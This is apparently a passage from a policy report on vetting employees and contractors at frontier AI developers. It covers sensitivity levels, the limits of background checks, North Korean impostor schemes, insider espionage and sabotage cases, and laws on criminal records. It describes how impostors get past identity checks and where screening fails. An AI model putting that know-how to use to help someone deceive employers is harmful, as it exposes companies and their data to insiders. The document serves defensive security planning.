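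The draft partly fills the gap that RAND's 2024 framework left for outside workers. Thiergart and colleagues also assign sensitivity levels to the staff of "external developers", meaning outside firms that build systems or components for the AI company. An agency engineer who fills a post inside the company would presumably take that post's level. A visiting academic or unpaid adviser may not hold a post, so the company would have to write down what they do before rating that work.

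### Three grades that start from queries

Khawam and Schnabel propose a simpler ranking in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article about foreign employees at American AI companies. They think most staff need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber abilities, warrant a deeper review of their ties to certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards warrant even more rigorous scrutiny.

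The middle grade treats some query access as sensitive in itself. Khawam and Schnabel point out that testing whether a model can help build a weapon may produce information that export law controls and release it to whoever runs the test. Internal models also tend to be more capable and less restricted than public ones. The SL5 Standard, by contrast, focuses mostly on who can get near the weights.

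Putting access to safeguards in the same top grade as access to weights is more debatable. Someone who disables safeguards can get dangerous answers immediately, but the developer can restore the safeguards, whereas it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. Khawam and Schnabel may still be right for a small company that wants few grades, since either kind of access can allow serious harm before anyone notices.

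The contractor in the Mythos Preview case would probably fall in the middle grade if Anthropic applied it to suppliers.

### What a worker can carry away without the weights

Either scheme could give a low level to someone who regularly hears a company's best ideas. This matters because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain in their RAND report on algorithmic insights, a thief who learned the latest algorithms could save years of work. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

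Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, while a stolen training method could improve every model the thief builds afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model's answers more useful. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have improved each model they trained, but they would still have needed computers, data and good engineers. A training method is therefore worth much more to a rival developer than to a criminal gang.

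Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism underlies the transformer, the design most large language models use, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. An insight is also easier to steal when many people need it for their work.

The 20 experts RAND consulted consistently ranked human intelligence threats first, ahead of hacking. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones. These are opinions and not a count of thefts, but they fit with how easily people talk about their work.

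A developer could rate each position twice, once for weights and once for insights, and use the higher result. RAND allows for different targets, such as its fourth security level for weights and its second for insights. The developer could also reduce what people in each position know. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which ranges from sharing sensitive research only within the teams that need it to having separate facilities and staff. A temporary worker assigned to one team could then reveal only that team's ideas. The drawback is that researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams.

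### Six outside workers

The table applies the method to six outside workers at a developer that follows the SL5 Standard. The levels are approximate because the standard does not rate these jobs.

| Worker | What the title suggests | What to check | Worst harm | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Simple queries | Unreleased models, grading instructions | Corrupted training data, leaked methods | SenL-1, or SenL-3 with an unreleased model |
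| Office temp | No sensitive access | Research leaders' email, slides and meetings | Leaked insights | SenL-1, or SenL-3 in a research leader's office |
| GPU repair technician | Broken hardware | Whether the machine holds weights, and who is watching | A hidden device or stolen component | SenL-2 with an escort, SenL-5 without |
| Cloud administrator | Storage and accounts | Power to grant access or reach encryption keys | Theft of every model | SenL-5 |
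| Interpretability researcher | Direct use of weights | Which model, and how code reaches it | Weights copied through research code | SenL-4, or SenL-5 if unescorted |
| Evaluation contractor | Simple queries | Unreleased models, disabled safeguards | Dangerous outputs, a shared login | SenL-3, or higher with weight access |

"Office temp" is the job title that is least reliable as a guide to access. A temp who covers reception for a fortnight learns little, but one who manages a research director's inbox may see every important result. Defence contractors have a similar problem. *New Paper Addresses Identity Gaps in High-Impact Support Roles* (2026), from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American industry group, recommends a method for finding high-impact jobs that require no security clearance and matching identity checks to their access. Such checks could expose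 an impostor, but they wouldn't stop a genuine temp from selling what they read.

Labellers are hard to place for a different reason. The SL5 Standard deals with corrupted data mainly by isolating and screening it, so the people who write the data can stay at a low level. But its drafters concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Khawam and Schnabel's middle grade, by contrast, could cover too many people, because a labeller who rates an unreleased model's answers is querying that model. A developer that applied the grade strictly might have to review the foreign ties of a very large workforce.

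The technician's level depends almost entirely on the escort. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protections in commercial AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks, so a technician left alone with a machine for a few minutes could do harm. An escort who doesn't know what the repair should look like may not notice an extra component. The administrator may work for another company and may never enter the building or open a model, but could give themselves access to every model.

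The researcher has less access than the job title suggests if the work concerns an old model whose weights are already public. Even with a frontier model, the SL5 Standard would not let the researcher type commands freely on the machines that hold it. All code would have to be tested and digitally signed first, which makes it harder to hide a copying tool in an experiment. The evaluation contractor's job title is more likely to understate the access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most current outside evaluations as "black-box", meaning that testers can send queries but cannot inspect the weights. However, black-box testers may be querying a model whose safeguards the developer has switched off.

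The annual review is also less effective for temporary staff. A temp on a three-month contract will leave before the review, and an agency engineer may change projects twice in that time while keeping the same title and all the old permissions. The developer would need to review these workers' levels at each new assignment.

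## Background checks and how well they work

Once a developer has ranked its jobs, it can start checking the people who will fill them. An ordinary commercial check in the United States takes a few days and mostly compares a candidate's answers on a form with database records. An investigation for a government security clearance can take months and may involve interviews with the candidate's former neighbours.

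AI developers publish almost nothing about where their own checks fall between these two. Anthropic's privacy notice for staff, which covers consultants as well as employees, provides for vetting before someone starts work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting. Neither statement describes the steps, so what follows mostly covers the practice of other employers.

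### What each step can find

A check starts with identity because every later step looks for records under a name. The employer compares a passport or driving licence with the person who presents it. This exposes crude forgeries, but a scan emailed by a remote applicant proves very little, because the document may be genuine and belong to somebody else.

US employers must also confirm that each employee may legally work. Many send the person's details to E-Verify, a government system that compares them with official records. It is much better at spotting invented details than stolen ones. In a 2009 evaluation for the government, the research firm Westat estimated that E-Verify wrongly cleared about 54 per cent of the unauthorised workers it processed, mainly because they had used real people's details. A staffing agency checks its own workers' eligibility, so the developer may never see their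 documents.

Universities will confirm degrees, and former employers will usually confirm dates and job titles, which is enough to catch invented experience. But many employers refuse to say more because they fear a lawsuit, so someone who was pushed out over missing files can have a work history that looks clean. Contractors also take longer to verify. An engineer with eight short contracts has eight clients to call, and a recruiter in a hurry may call only the last one.

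The United States has no complete public list of convictions, so screening firms search commercial databases and court records in the counties where the candidate reports having lived. These searches can miss convictions abroad, and they don't cover conduct that never reached a court. The FBI's fingerprint records are broader, but employers can search them only if a law authorises it. The Attorney General reported in 2006 that about half of the FBI's arrest records lacked a final outcome. Separate laws govern whether a conviction should exclude a candidate.

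Checking a name against government sanctions lists takes seconds. It identifies only people whom a government has publicly named, and a covert agent will have avoided being named. The check is a little more useful if the employer also looks up the candidate's past employers and universities, since the United States restricts exports to several Chinese universities with military ties.

A credit report lists missed payments and bankruptcies, which are signs of money trouble that may make someone easier to bribe. It doesn't list wealth, so it wouldn't have flagged the $540,000 in cash that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, paid for a house. It also leaves out loans from relatives and most gambling.

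Questions about foreign ties depend heavily on the candidate's honesty. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, take their questions from US arms-export rules, which cover regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial links. Most people with such ties will never do any harm. A developer can compare the answers with company registers and published papers, but those records won't show whether someone has threatened the candidate's parents.

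Ties can also form after the check. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a court filing described regular contact between him and a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reported that his lawyer called the allegations out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. If the contact began after OpenAI hired him, a truthful answer on a hiring form would not have disclosed it.

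References are usually friendly because the candidate picks them, so a careful investigator asks each one who else knows the candidate and then talks to those people. Interviews with the candidate help clear up gaps and contradictions but are a poor way to detect lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Federal law bars most private employers from using a lie detector instead.

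### The private SF-86

The SL5 Standard would require something much closer to a clearance investigation. Thiergart and colleagues want workers at all five sensitivity levels to fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US clearance applicants. The government's form runs to more than 100 pages and asks about ten years of homes and jobs, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and trouble with the police.

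The private version would be limited to sources that a company can lawfully use, which exclude intelligence files. It would also deter lying less, because lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while someone who lies to a company usually risks little more than losing the job.

At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators would also interview the candidate and references to judge character and reliability. The developer would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, with the interval shortening to 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from the company's monitoring would also trigger a new screening. The two intervals differ by only five months, even though SenL-1 covers ordinary office staff and SenL-5 covers people with custody of weights, so most of the difference between levels comes from the interviews and from how closely the company watches people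 between screenings.

For temporary staff in the lowest-level roles, the form seems excessive. An agency receptionist, for example, would have to disclose a great deal for two weeks' work. At the highest level, the process seems slow, and an engineer on a three-month contract might finish much of the work before the investigators finish the vetting. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting if the developer adds compensating controls, which they describe in a separate framework document. A manager with a deadline will want to use that exception often, and a developer that lets its contractors work this way has in effect replaced vetting with those controls.

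### How officials decide

Somebody then has to decide what the findings mean. For access to classified information, US officials use Security Executive Agent Directive 4, known as SEAD-4, which took effect in June 2017. It sets out 13 areas of concern:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
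- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

For each area, the directive describes facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, unpaid debts raise a concern, but they count for less if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the person has dealt with them responsibly. Officials then consider the person as a whole, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether someone could use the conduct to blackmail them. Officials must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

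A developer could borrow the directive's method, which makes whoever decides give a reason and consider the other side, but copying its list of factors would be a mistake. A contractor's sexual behaviour is mostly none of a developer's business, and the section on foreign preference makes little sense for a Canadian researcher, who may reasonably prefer Canada. Nearly everyone the directive covers is an American citizen, because clearances are almost entirely limited to citizens. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that AI companies adapt the directive only for their most sensitive jobs, and include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors to weigh.

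The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, let a government agency take someone on provisionally once investigators have completed the most productive record checks. The agency makes its final decision after the full investigation, and a person who fails goes through whatever appeal or review applies to the post. By contrast, a developer that dislikes what it finds about a temporary worker can simply ask the staffing agency to send somebody else.

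### Continuous vetting

Until recently, the US government reinvestigated people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances about every ten. Someone with a top secret clearance could go bankrupt in the first year without the government finding out until the fifth. The government has since moved to continuous vetting, in which automated systems search criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when something changes. By October 2021 the Pentagon had enrolled its whole cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people.

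Under ODNI's standards, an agency enrols a person after a favourable decision. It must then assess every alert, decide whether to investigate further, and act immediately if there may be an imminent and serious threat. Enrolment ends when the person stops working for the government.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets most people with clearances, still collects an updated SF-86 every five years. However, its *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* acknowledges that deferring the old reinvestigations has meant far fewer interviews with workers and employers. Automated checks detect an arrest quickly, but they are less likely to reveal that a technician has become bitter about work or has a new friend who asks odd questions. A colleague might mention these things in an interview.

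A developer could buy a commercial service that monitors court and credit records, with the worker's consent where the law requires it. Copying the way US agencies share responsibility would be harder. Each person in the federal vetting system has one primary agency, which handles alerts and must notify any other agency the person works for. No company has that role for an evaluation contractor who tests models for three AI companies, so if one quietly drops the contractor for suspicious behaviour, the other two may never hear about it.

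### North Korean workers with American names

An impostor can pass nearly all of these checks, because they examine the person whose identity the impostor has taken. North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under real or invented American identities and send their wages to their government, which uses the money for its weapons programmes. A 2025 Fortune article, *‘Anthony from Staten Island’ said he developed a chat tool for Meta*, reported that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had unknowingly hired thousands of these workers. It cited United Nations estimates that the scheme brings in $200 million to $600 million a year.

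Accomplices in the United States receive company laptops and keep them switched on so that North Korean workers appear to be logging in from American homes. In July 2025, a court sentenced one accomplice, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison. She had helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies in a scheme that used 68 stolen identities and earned more than $17 million. In December 2025, Amazon's chief security officer wrote that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

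KnowBe4, a firm that trains other companies' staff to recognise fraud, hired one of these workers in 2024. It held four video interviews, compared the candidate's face with the photo on the application, and ran a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. The photo was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the problem only when the new laptop began loading malicious software.

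Identity checks catch impostors when they link a name to a physical person and a place. An employer can ask the new worker to collect the laptop in person and show the original identity document, and can refuse to send equipment to an address that doesn't match the document. Software can compare a live face with the document's photo and look for signs of a recording or a mask. A recruiter can call past employers on numbers found independently, and search earlier applications for the same phone number or passages of text. The FBI recommends that companies do as much hiring as possible in person and audit the hiring practices of their staffing agencies. Those audits matter particularly to a developer that never interviews its agency workers itself.

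Accents and foreign-sounding names are bad clues. Socure, an identity-verification company, interviewed "Anthony", who had an Italian-sounding surname and an accent that didn't fit it. Socure's Rivka Little told Fortune that this sort of mismatch would vanish if the workers chose better names. She found the inconsistencies in his online history more telling. He also struggled when the questions required him to explain his answers in more detail.

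People have already applied for jobs at AI developers under false identities. Anthropic disclosed such applications in the filing for its stock-market listing and said it expected more, though the passage Constantin quotes doesn't mention North Korea.

North Korean operatives have also targeted honest applicants. *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (Lyngaas, 2025) described a counterfeit recruitment site that advertised jobs including a product manager for Claude. The operatives hoped candidates would run a malicious file as part of a coding test, giving the operatives lasting access to their computers. The security firm Validin, which found the site, knew of no victims at that point. A visiting researcher who had fallen for it could still pass a background check and bring an infected laptop to work.

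### Spies and saboteurs who passed

The most direct evidence on vetting comes from people who passed it and later betrayed their employer. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), written for the US Defense Department's personnel research centre, reviews 209 cases between 1947 and 2015. Very few of the spies who held clearances seem to have sought them in order to spy. Most turned to spying later, for money or out of resentment or divided loyalty. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962, approached the Soviets in 1985, and passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying for them. Ana Montes was an exception. She had agreed to help Cuba before she joined US military intelligence in 1985, but she still passed her vetting and worked there for 16 years.

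Employees of AI developers have followed a similar pattern. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. According to the indictment, Google hired him in 2019 and he began copying files in 2022, so a background check at hiring would probably have found nothing relevant.

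These cases make vetting look worse than it is because they include only spies who got in and were eventually caught. No study can count the people whom vetting rejected or deterred from applying. But the cases suggest that most malicious insiders form their intent after they are hired, so a pre-hire check can find only the minority who already had it.

Research on ordinary workplaces gives little reason to rely on arrest records. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems and found that 30 per cent of the saboteurs had previously been arrested. Arrests may be just as common in the general population, since Brame and colleagues (2012) estimated that at least 30 per cent of Americans have been arrested by the age of 23.

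*Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts et al., 2007) followed more than 900 New Zealanders to the age of 26 and found that those with criminal convictions as adolescents were no more likely than others to steal from an employer or otherwise misbehave at work. Bernerth and colleagues (2012) found that employees with better credit scores tended to perform better, but found no link between the scores and misconduct. Neither study concerned espionage, and a conviction for selling trade secrets is more relevant to an employer than one for teenage shoplifting. But a developer has little evidence for treating any debt or old offence as a sign of danger.

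Vetting also fails when the firm doing it skips required checks. USIS, a private company, carried out background investigations for the US government, including the 2011 reinvestigation of Edward Snowden. In January 2014, the Justice Department accused it of "dumping" at least 665,000 investigations between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 per cent of its total for those years. The central allegation was that, to meet revenue targets, USIS told the government these investigations were finished when it had skipped some or all of the quality reviews its contract required. Some of the investigations may therefore have been sound, although accounts of the case often call them incomplete. In 2015 the company's owner settled, with no finding of liability, by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it.

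AI developers buy their checks from private firms too. An agency that supplies a worker often chooses the firm and pays for the check, and earns nothing until the worker starts. A "cleared" certificate is weak evidence unless the developer occasionally asks for the underlying file and repeats part of the check.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a careful and accurate check would mostly flag honest people, because so few workers are malicious. As a made-up example, suppose a developer and its suppliers screen 10,000 people, 5 of whom are malicious. If the check catches 80 per cent of the malicious people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will flag 4 malicious people and about 500 honest ones.

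| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | about 500 | about 504 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,495 | about 9,496 |

The check lowers the chance that a randomly chosen worker is malicious from 1 in 2,000 before screening to about 1 in 9,500 among those who pass. But a developer that rejected everyone the check flagged would turn away about 125 honest people for each malicious one.

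The US National Research Council did a similar calculation for lie detectors in 2003, assuming 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent employees. If the testers relaxed it until only about 40 innocent employees failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

A second check on the people flagged helps considerably. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 3 malicious people and 25 honest ones would remain, and 28 people are few enough for an investigator to look at closely. In practice the mistakes would often be related, since an interviewer who has just read about someone's debts may be suspicious for the same reason that the computer flagged them.

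A flag is also more likely to be correct in a group where malicious people are more common. If 2 of the 200 people with weight access were malicious, the original check would flag about a dozen people, and roughly one in seven of them would be a real threat. This is a reason to spend money on deep vetting for a few sensitive jobs and to check little more than identity and work history for the rest.

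### Vetting against a state

A state with time and money can prepare a candidate whose passport, degree and bank account are in order. The SL5 Standard assumes opponents who might spend up to $1 billion on an operation. Thiergart and colleagues call their sensitivity levels the strongest approximation of government clearances that is feasible in the private sector, but they doubt that these levels are enough.

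The SL5 Task Force's later wording offers two routes, a formal government partnership and sensitivity levels. The Task Force thinks the partnership would give the strongest assurance, but the government would have to take part and might need new legal authority. Companies could run the sensitivity levels on their own, though information the government holds would help them greatly.

Companies can't get security clearances for every worker they consider a risk. RAND explains that an applicant needs a government agency as a sponsor and must need classified information for their official duties. A developer with a classified contract can get clearances for the people who work on it. A technician who repairs the machines that hold a commercial model usually doesn't need classified information, even if they could do a lot of damage.

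In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo proposed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to design screening for AI workers with access to sensitive systems. Nevo doubted that companies would pay for enough security on their own, because others would bear most of the harm from a theft and a company that spent heavily could fall behind its rivals. The screening might need exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cited nuclear regulation as a precedent. Nuclear plants in the United States must investigate people, including contractors, before giving them unescorted access to protected areas. Nevo also wanted AI staff to have a clear way to contact the government when someone threatens them, which might help with coercion that starts long after a background check.

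Some of this became policy on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. Help with personnel vetting is one of several things the partnerships "may include", along with shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises, so the agencies could comply fully without vetting anyone. The memorandum also gives companies and workers no enforceable rights, and it depends on available funds.

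Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could search its own records, keep the sensitive findings, and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would avoid a problem with California's disclosure rules, which can entitle a candidate to a copy of an outside investigator's report and so might alert a suspected agent. But an honest person whom officials had confused with someone else could lose a job without ever learning why, and the company couldn't spot the error from the recommendation alone. The calculation above suggests that there could be many more such people than spies.

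The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. By late November no agency appeared to have announced a vetting partnership with an AI developer, though a partnership could have started privately. Meanwhile, the companies have hired people who used to do this work for the government. Constantin, relaying the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has taken on people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Former officers know how agencies investigate people, but they can no longer search the agencies' records.

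## Criminal records and who may be excluded

No law appears to bar people with criminal convictions from working with frontier model weights, although bank tellers, dock workers and people who handle anthrax all face legal bars of some kind. A developer could lawfully hire someone convicted of hacking to run the machines that store its best model. In San Francisco, it might not even be allowed to reject that person because of the conviction.

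None of the laws and codes discussed earlier lists offences that disqualify a worker, though it is hard to prove that no such rule exists anywhere. Legislators have mostly told developers what to protect and left staffing decisions to them. Nearly all the frontier AI rules surveyed in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access.

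Bills now before Congress could bring a rule on convictions closer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, including how they secure unpublished weights. The official could conceivably include a rule on convictions, though the bill doesn't list one among the topics the requirements must cover. A Senate bill of 29 September, S. 5601, would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report their policies on personnel vetting and recertify them at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A supplier that ignores convictions could apparently comply by reporting that policy. An amendment drafted in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the Pentagon give AI contractors only voluntary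 guidance on insider threats.

### Bars in other fields

American law excludes people with convictions from several kinds of sensitive work, and the rules differ a great deal.

| Field and rule | Offences | How long | Way back in | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks (12 USC 1829) | Dishonesty, breach of trust, money laundering | Usually until seven years after the offence or five after release; no end date for listed financial crimes | Written consent from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Those who work as employees in all but name, or who influence the bank's affairs |
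| Dangerous pathogens (18 USC 175b) | Any crime punishable by more than a year in prison | For life | No waiver in the statute | Everyone |
| Ports (49 CFR 1572.103) | Listed felonies, from treason and murder to fraud and smuggling | For life for the gravest; otherwise until seven years after conviction and five after release | Waiver, except for espionage, sedition, treason and terrorism | Everyone who needs unescorted entry |
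| Nuclear plants (10 CFR 73.56 and 73.57) | No list | No fixed period | Review of a refusal | Everyone who needs unescorted entry |
| Most sensitive security clearances (Bond Amendment) | Any crime that led to a sentence of more than a year and at least a year in prison | For life | Waiver in a "meritorious case" | Yes |

The banking rule applies to anyone who takes part in running an insured bank, and a bank that knowingly ignores it commits a crime. For bank fraud and certain other financial crimes, the FDIC can't consent to the person's participation in the first ten years after conviction unless the sentencing court agrees. The pathogen rule is the harshest and covers even people under indictment. Under it, someone convicted of felony car theft at 19 can never lawfully handle Ebola virus in an American laboratory without a pardon or similar relief.

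At nuclear plants, by contrast, the operator sends a worker's fingerprints to the FBI, considers any record that comes back, and decides whether the person is trustworthy and reliable. It can't refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal, or an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome. The worker can correct the record before the operator makes a final decision.

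Congress has loosened two of these bars. From 2000, the Smith Amendment barred people sentenced to more than a year from holding a Pentagon clearance at any level. In 2008 Congress replaced it with the Bond Amendment, whose conviction rule covers only access to the most sensitive information, such as intelligence sources and nuclear weapon designs. Congress added the time limits in the banking rule in December 2022. Before then, someone convicted of a minor theft could still need the FDIC's consent to work at a bank decades later.

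### Orders aimed at one person

Even where no general rule applies, a government or court may have restricted a particular person.

The Commerce Department can deny someone export privileges for up to ten years after certain convictions, including for breaking export, sanctions or espionage laws. That person may not take part in exporting items covered by the department's rules, and other people may not help them do it. The State Department has a similar power over military technology. After a conviction under the Arms Export Control Act, it normally debars the person for three years, and the debarment continues until the department approves the person's application for reinstatement.

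Neither order bars a developer from employing the person. An engineer under a denial order could still repair a training cluster in Texas, but couldn't help ship chips or controlled software abroad. Whether the order also affects work with model weights depends on how export law classifies them.

When a US federal judge sentences someone to supervised release, a period of monitoring after prison, the judge may also bar them from a specified occupation or limit how they practise it, provided the restriction has a reasonably direct relationship to the crime. For most computer crimes, supervised release lasts up to three years. Kevin Mitnick, who served about five years for hacking telephone and software companies, left prison in January 2000 and needed his probation officer's permission to use a computer for most of the next three years. English courts can impose comparable limits for up to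 five years through serious crime prevention orders.

Both departments publish lists of the people they have restricted, which a developer can check in minutes. Court conditions appear in the case file instead. A developer that knows someone was recently convicted should ask for the judgment, because giving that person an administrator's login might put them in breach of it.

### Laws that limit exclusion

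Employment and privacy laws limit a developer's freedom to impose its own ban on people with criminal records. They mostly require a connection between the offence and the job, and rarely forbid exclusion altogether.

At federal level, discrimination law limits how employers can use criminal records. Shannon and colleagues (2017) estimated that 8 per cent of American adults had a felony conviction in 2010, compared with 33 per cent of Black men. An employer that rejects everyone with a record therefore excludes Black applicants far more often, and may have to show that the policy is necessary for the job. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, advised employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and then to let the applicant respond. An arrest alone doesn't prove that the applicant committed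 an offence.

An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to claims based on a policy's unequal effects. Private lawsuits remain possible, and a worker supplied by a staffing agency can often sue the client as well as the agency if the client controls the work.

California's Fair Chance Act applies to employers with five or more employees. An employer can't ask about convictions until it has made a conditional offer. Before withdrawing the offer because of a conviction, it must assess whether the record has a "direct and adverse relationship" with the specific duties of the job. It must tell the applicant in writing which conviction is the problem, enclose any report it relied on, and allow at least five business days for a reply. The applicant can dispute the record or send evidence of rehabilitation, which the employer must consider before it decides.

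State regulations extend these duties to staffing agencies and to the companies that use their workers. A developer generally can't ask an agency to send only people with clean records. The state act protects applicants for employment, so it probably doesn't cover a self-employed consultant, although courts look at how the person works and not just at the contract's title.

New York City's law is clearer about contractors because the city's human rights code expressly protects freelancers and independent contractors. It also requires employers to make a conditional offer before considering a criminal record. After that, the employer may refuse someone only if the offence relates directly to the job or hiring them would pose an unreasonable risk to people or property. The employer must weigh eight factors set by state law, including the person's age at the time of the offence and the years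 since. An AI developer could very likely refuse someone recently convicted of selling an employer's source code, but for almost any job it could not refuse someone over an old drunk-driving conviction.

Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process information about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The rule protects anyone whose record an organisation handles, whether or not they are an employee. In 2022 Spain's data protection authority fined an Amazon delivery company €2 million for requiring self-employed drivers to provide certificates showing that they had no criminal record. The authority treated even a certificate showing no convictions as data about convictions.

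The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so its clause on background checks probably doesn't count as a law that authorises criminal-record checks. A developer that follows the Code would have to look for authority in each country's law, and may be able to check a contractor's record in one office but not in another.

In England and Wales, most convictions become "spent" after a set time. A conviction that led to a prison sentence of a year or less is spent one year after the sentence ends. The wait is four years for sentences of between one and four years, and seven years for most longer ones, but convictions for some serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences never become spent. By law, a spent conviction is not a proper ground for excluding someone from an occupation or employment, though a rejected applicant has few practical ways to enforce this. Parliament has exempted jobs such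 as medicine, law and some posts in finance, where employers may ask about spent convictions, but it has not exempted work at an AI developer.

Most of these limits have an exception for exclusions required by statute. California's act, for example, doesn't apply where another law requires an employer to check for convictions or restrict people who have them. A bank can therefore easily defend rejecting a convicted embezzler when federal law requires it, but a developer that does so under its own policy has to justify the decision.

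### The Akhter brothers

The best recent example of why old convictions should be taken seriously is the case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twins from Virginia. In June 2015 they pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into private and government computers. They had committed some of the offences while working as contractors for federal agencies. Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, adds that Sohaib had plotted to take colleagues' personal information at the State Department and to install hidden hardware for monitoring government systems. Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months in prison, and Sohaib to two years.

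Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies, hired the brothers in 2023 and 2024. The company told CyberScoop that its background checks went back seven years (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach*). The guilty pleas were about eight or nine years old by then, but an online search for the brothers' names could have found them.

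The brothers misused their access before anyone noticed. According to the Department of Justice's press release on Sohaib's conviction (2026), Muneeb asked Sohaib on 1 February 2025 for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Opexus ran the complaints portal, and Sohaib looked the password up in its database. One of the brothers, or someone working with them, then used it to get into the complainant's email.

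Opexus discovered Sohaib's conviction later that month and fired both brothers in a video meeting on 18 February. The company shut off Sohaib's access but forgot Muneeb's. Within about five minutes he was back in the network, and over the next few hours the brothers deleted around 96 databases of government information. Muneeb also took 1,805 EEOC files and tax information on at least 450 people.

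Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026, but Sims reports that he has since written to the court from prison, trying to withdraw his plea. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords, and possessing a gun despite his earlier felony. He faces up to 21 years. His sentencing was due on 9 September, but the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated in July, lists a hearing on 16 December without specifying which brother it is for. Neither sentence appears to be public yet.

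A legal bar would not have kept the brothers out if it had the same seven-year limit as Opexus's screening policy, which was too short to reach the relevant convictions. Opexus already had some duty to screen. A letter from the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), published as *Chair Cassidy seeks answers on OPEXUS cyber breach calls for more safeguards*, points out that the company's federal cloud certification required personnel screening policies.

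Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. That would have found both men's guilty pleas when they applied, but would have missed them from June 2025 onward. Under English law, the convictions would have been spent even earlier. Counting from the day of sentencing, Sohaib's would have been spent in October 2021 and Muneeb's in January 2023.

The firing was also partly to blame, because one of the brothers still had a working login when the company fired them. They had already misused their access, but the mass deletion began only then. A developer that discovers a current contractor's old conviction should cut off the contractor's access before discussing the conviction with them, even if it expects to keep them on.

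### How risk falls with time

The Akhters reoffended in much the same way about ten years after their first guilty pleas. Research on larger groups suggests that this is uncommon.

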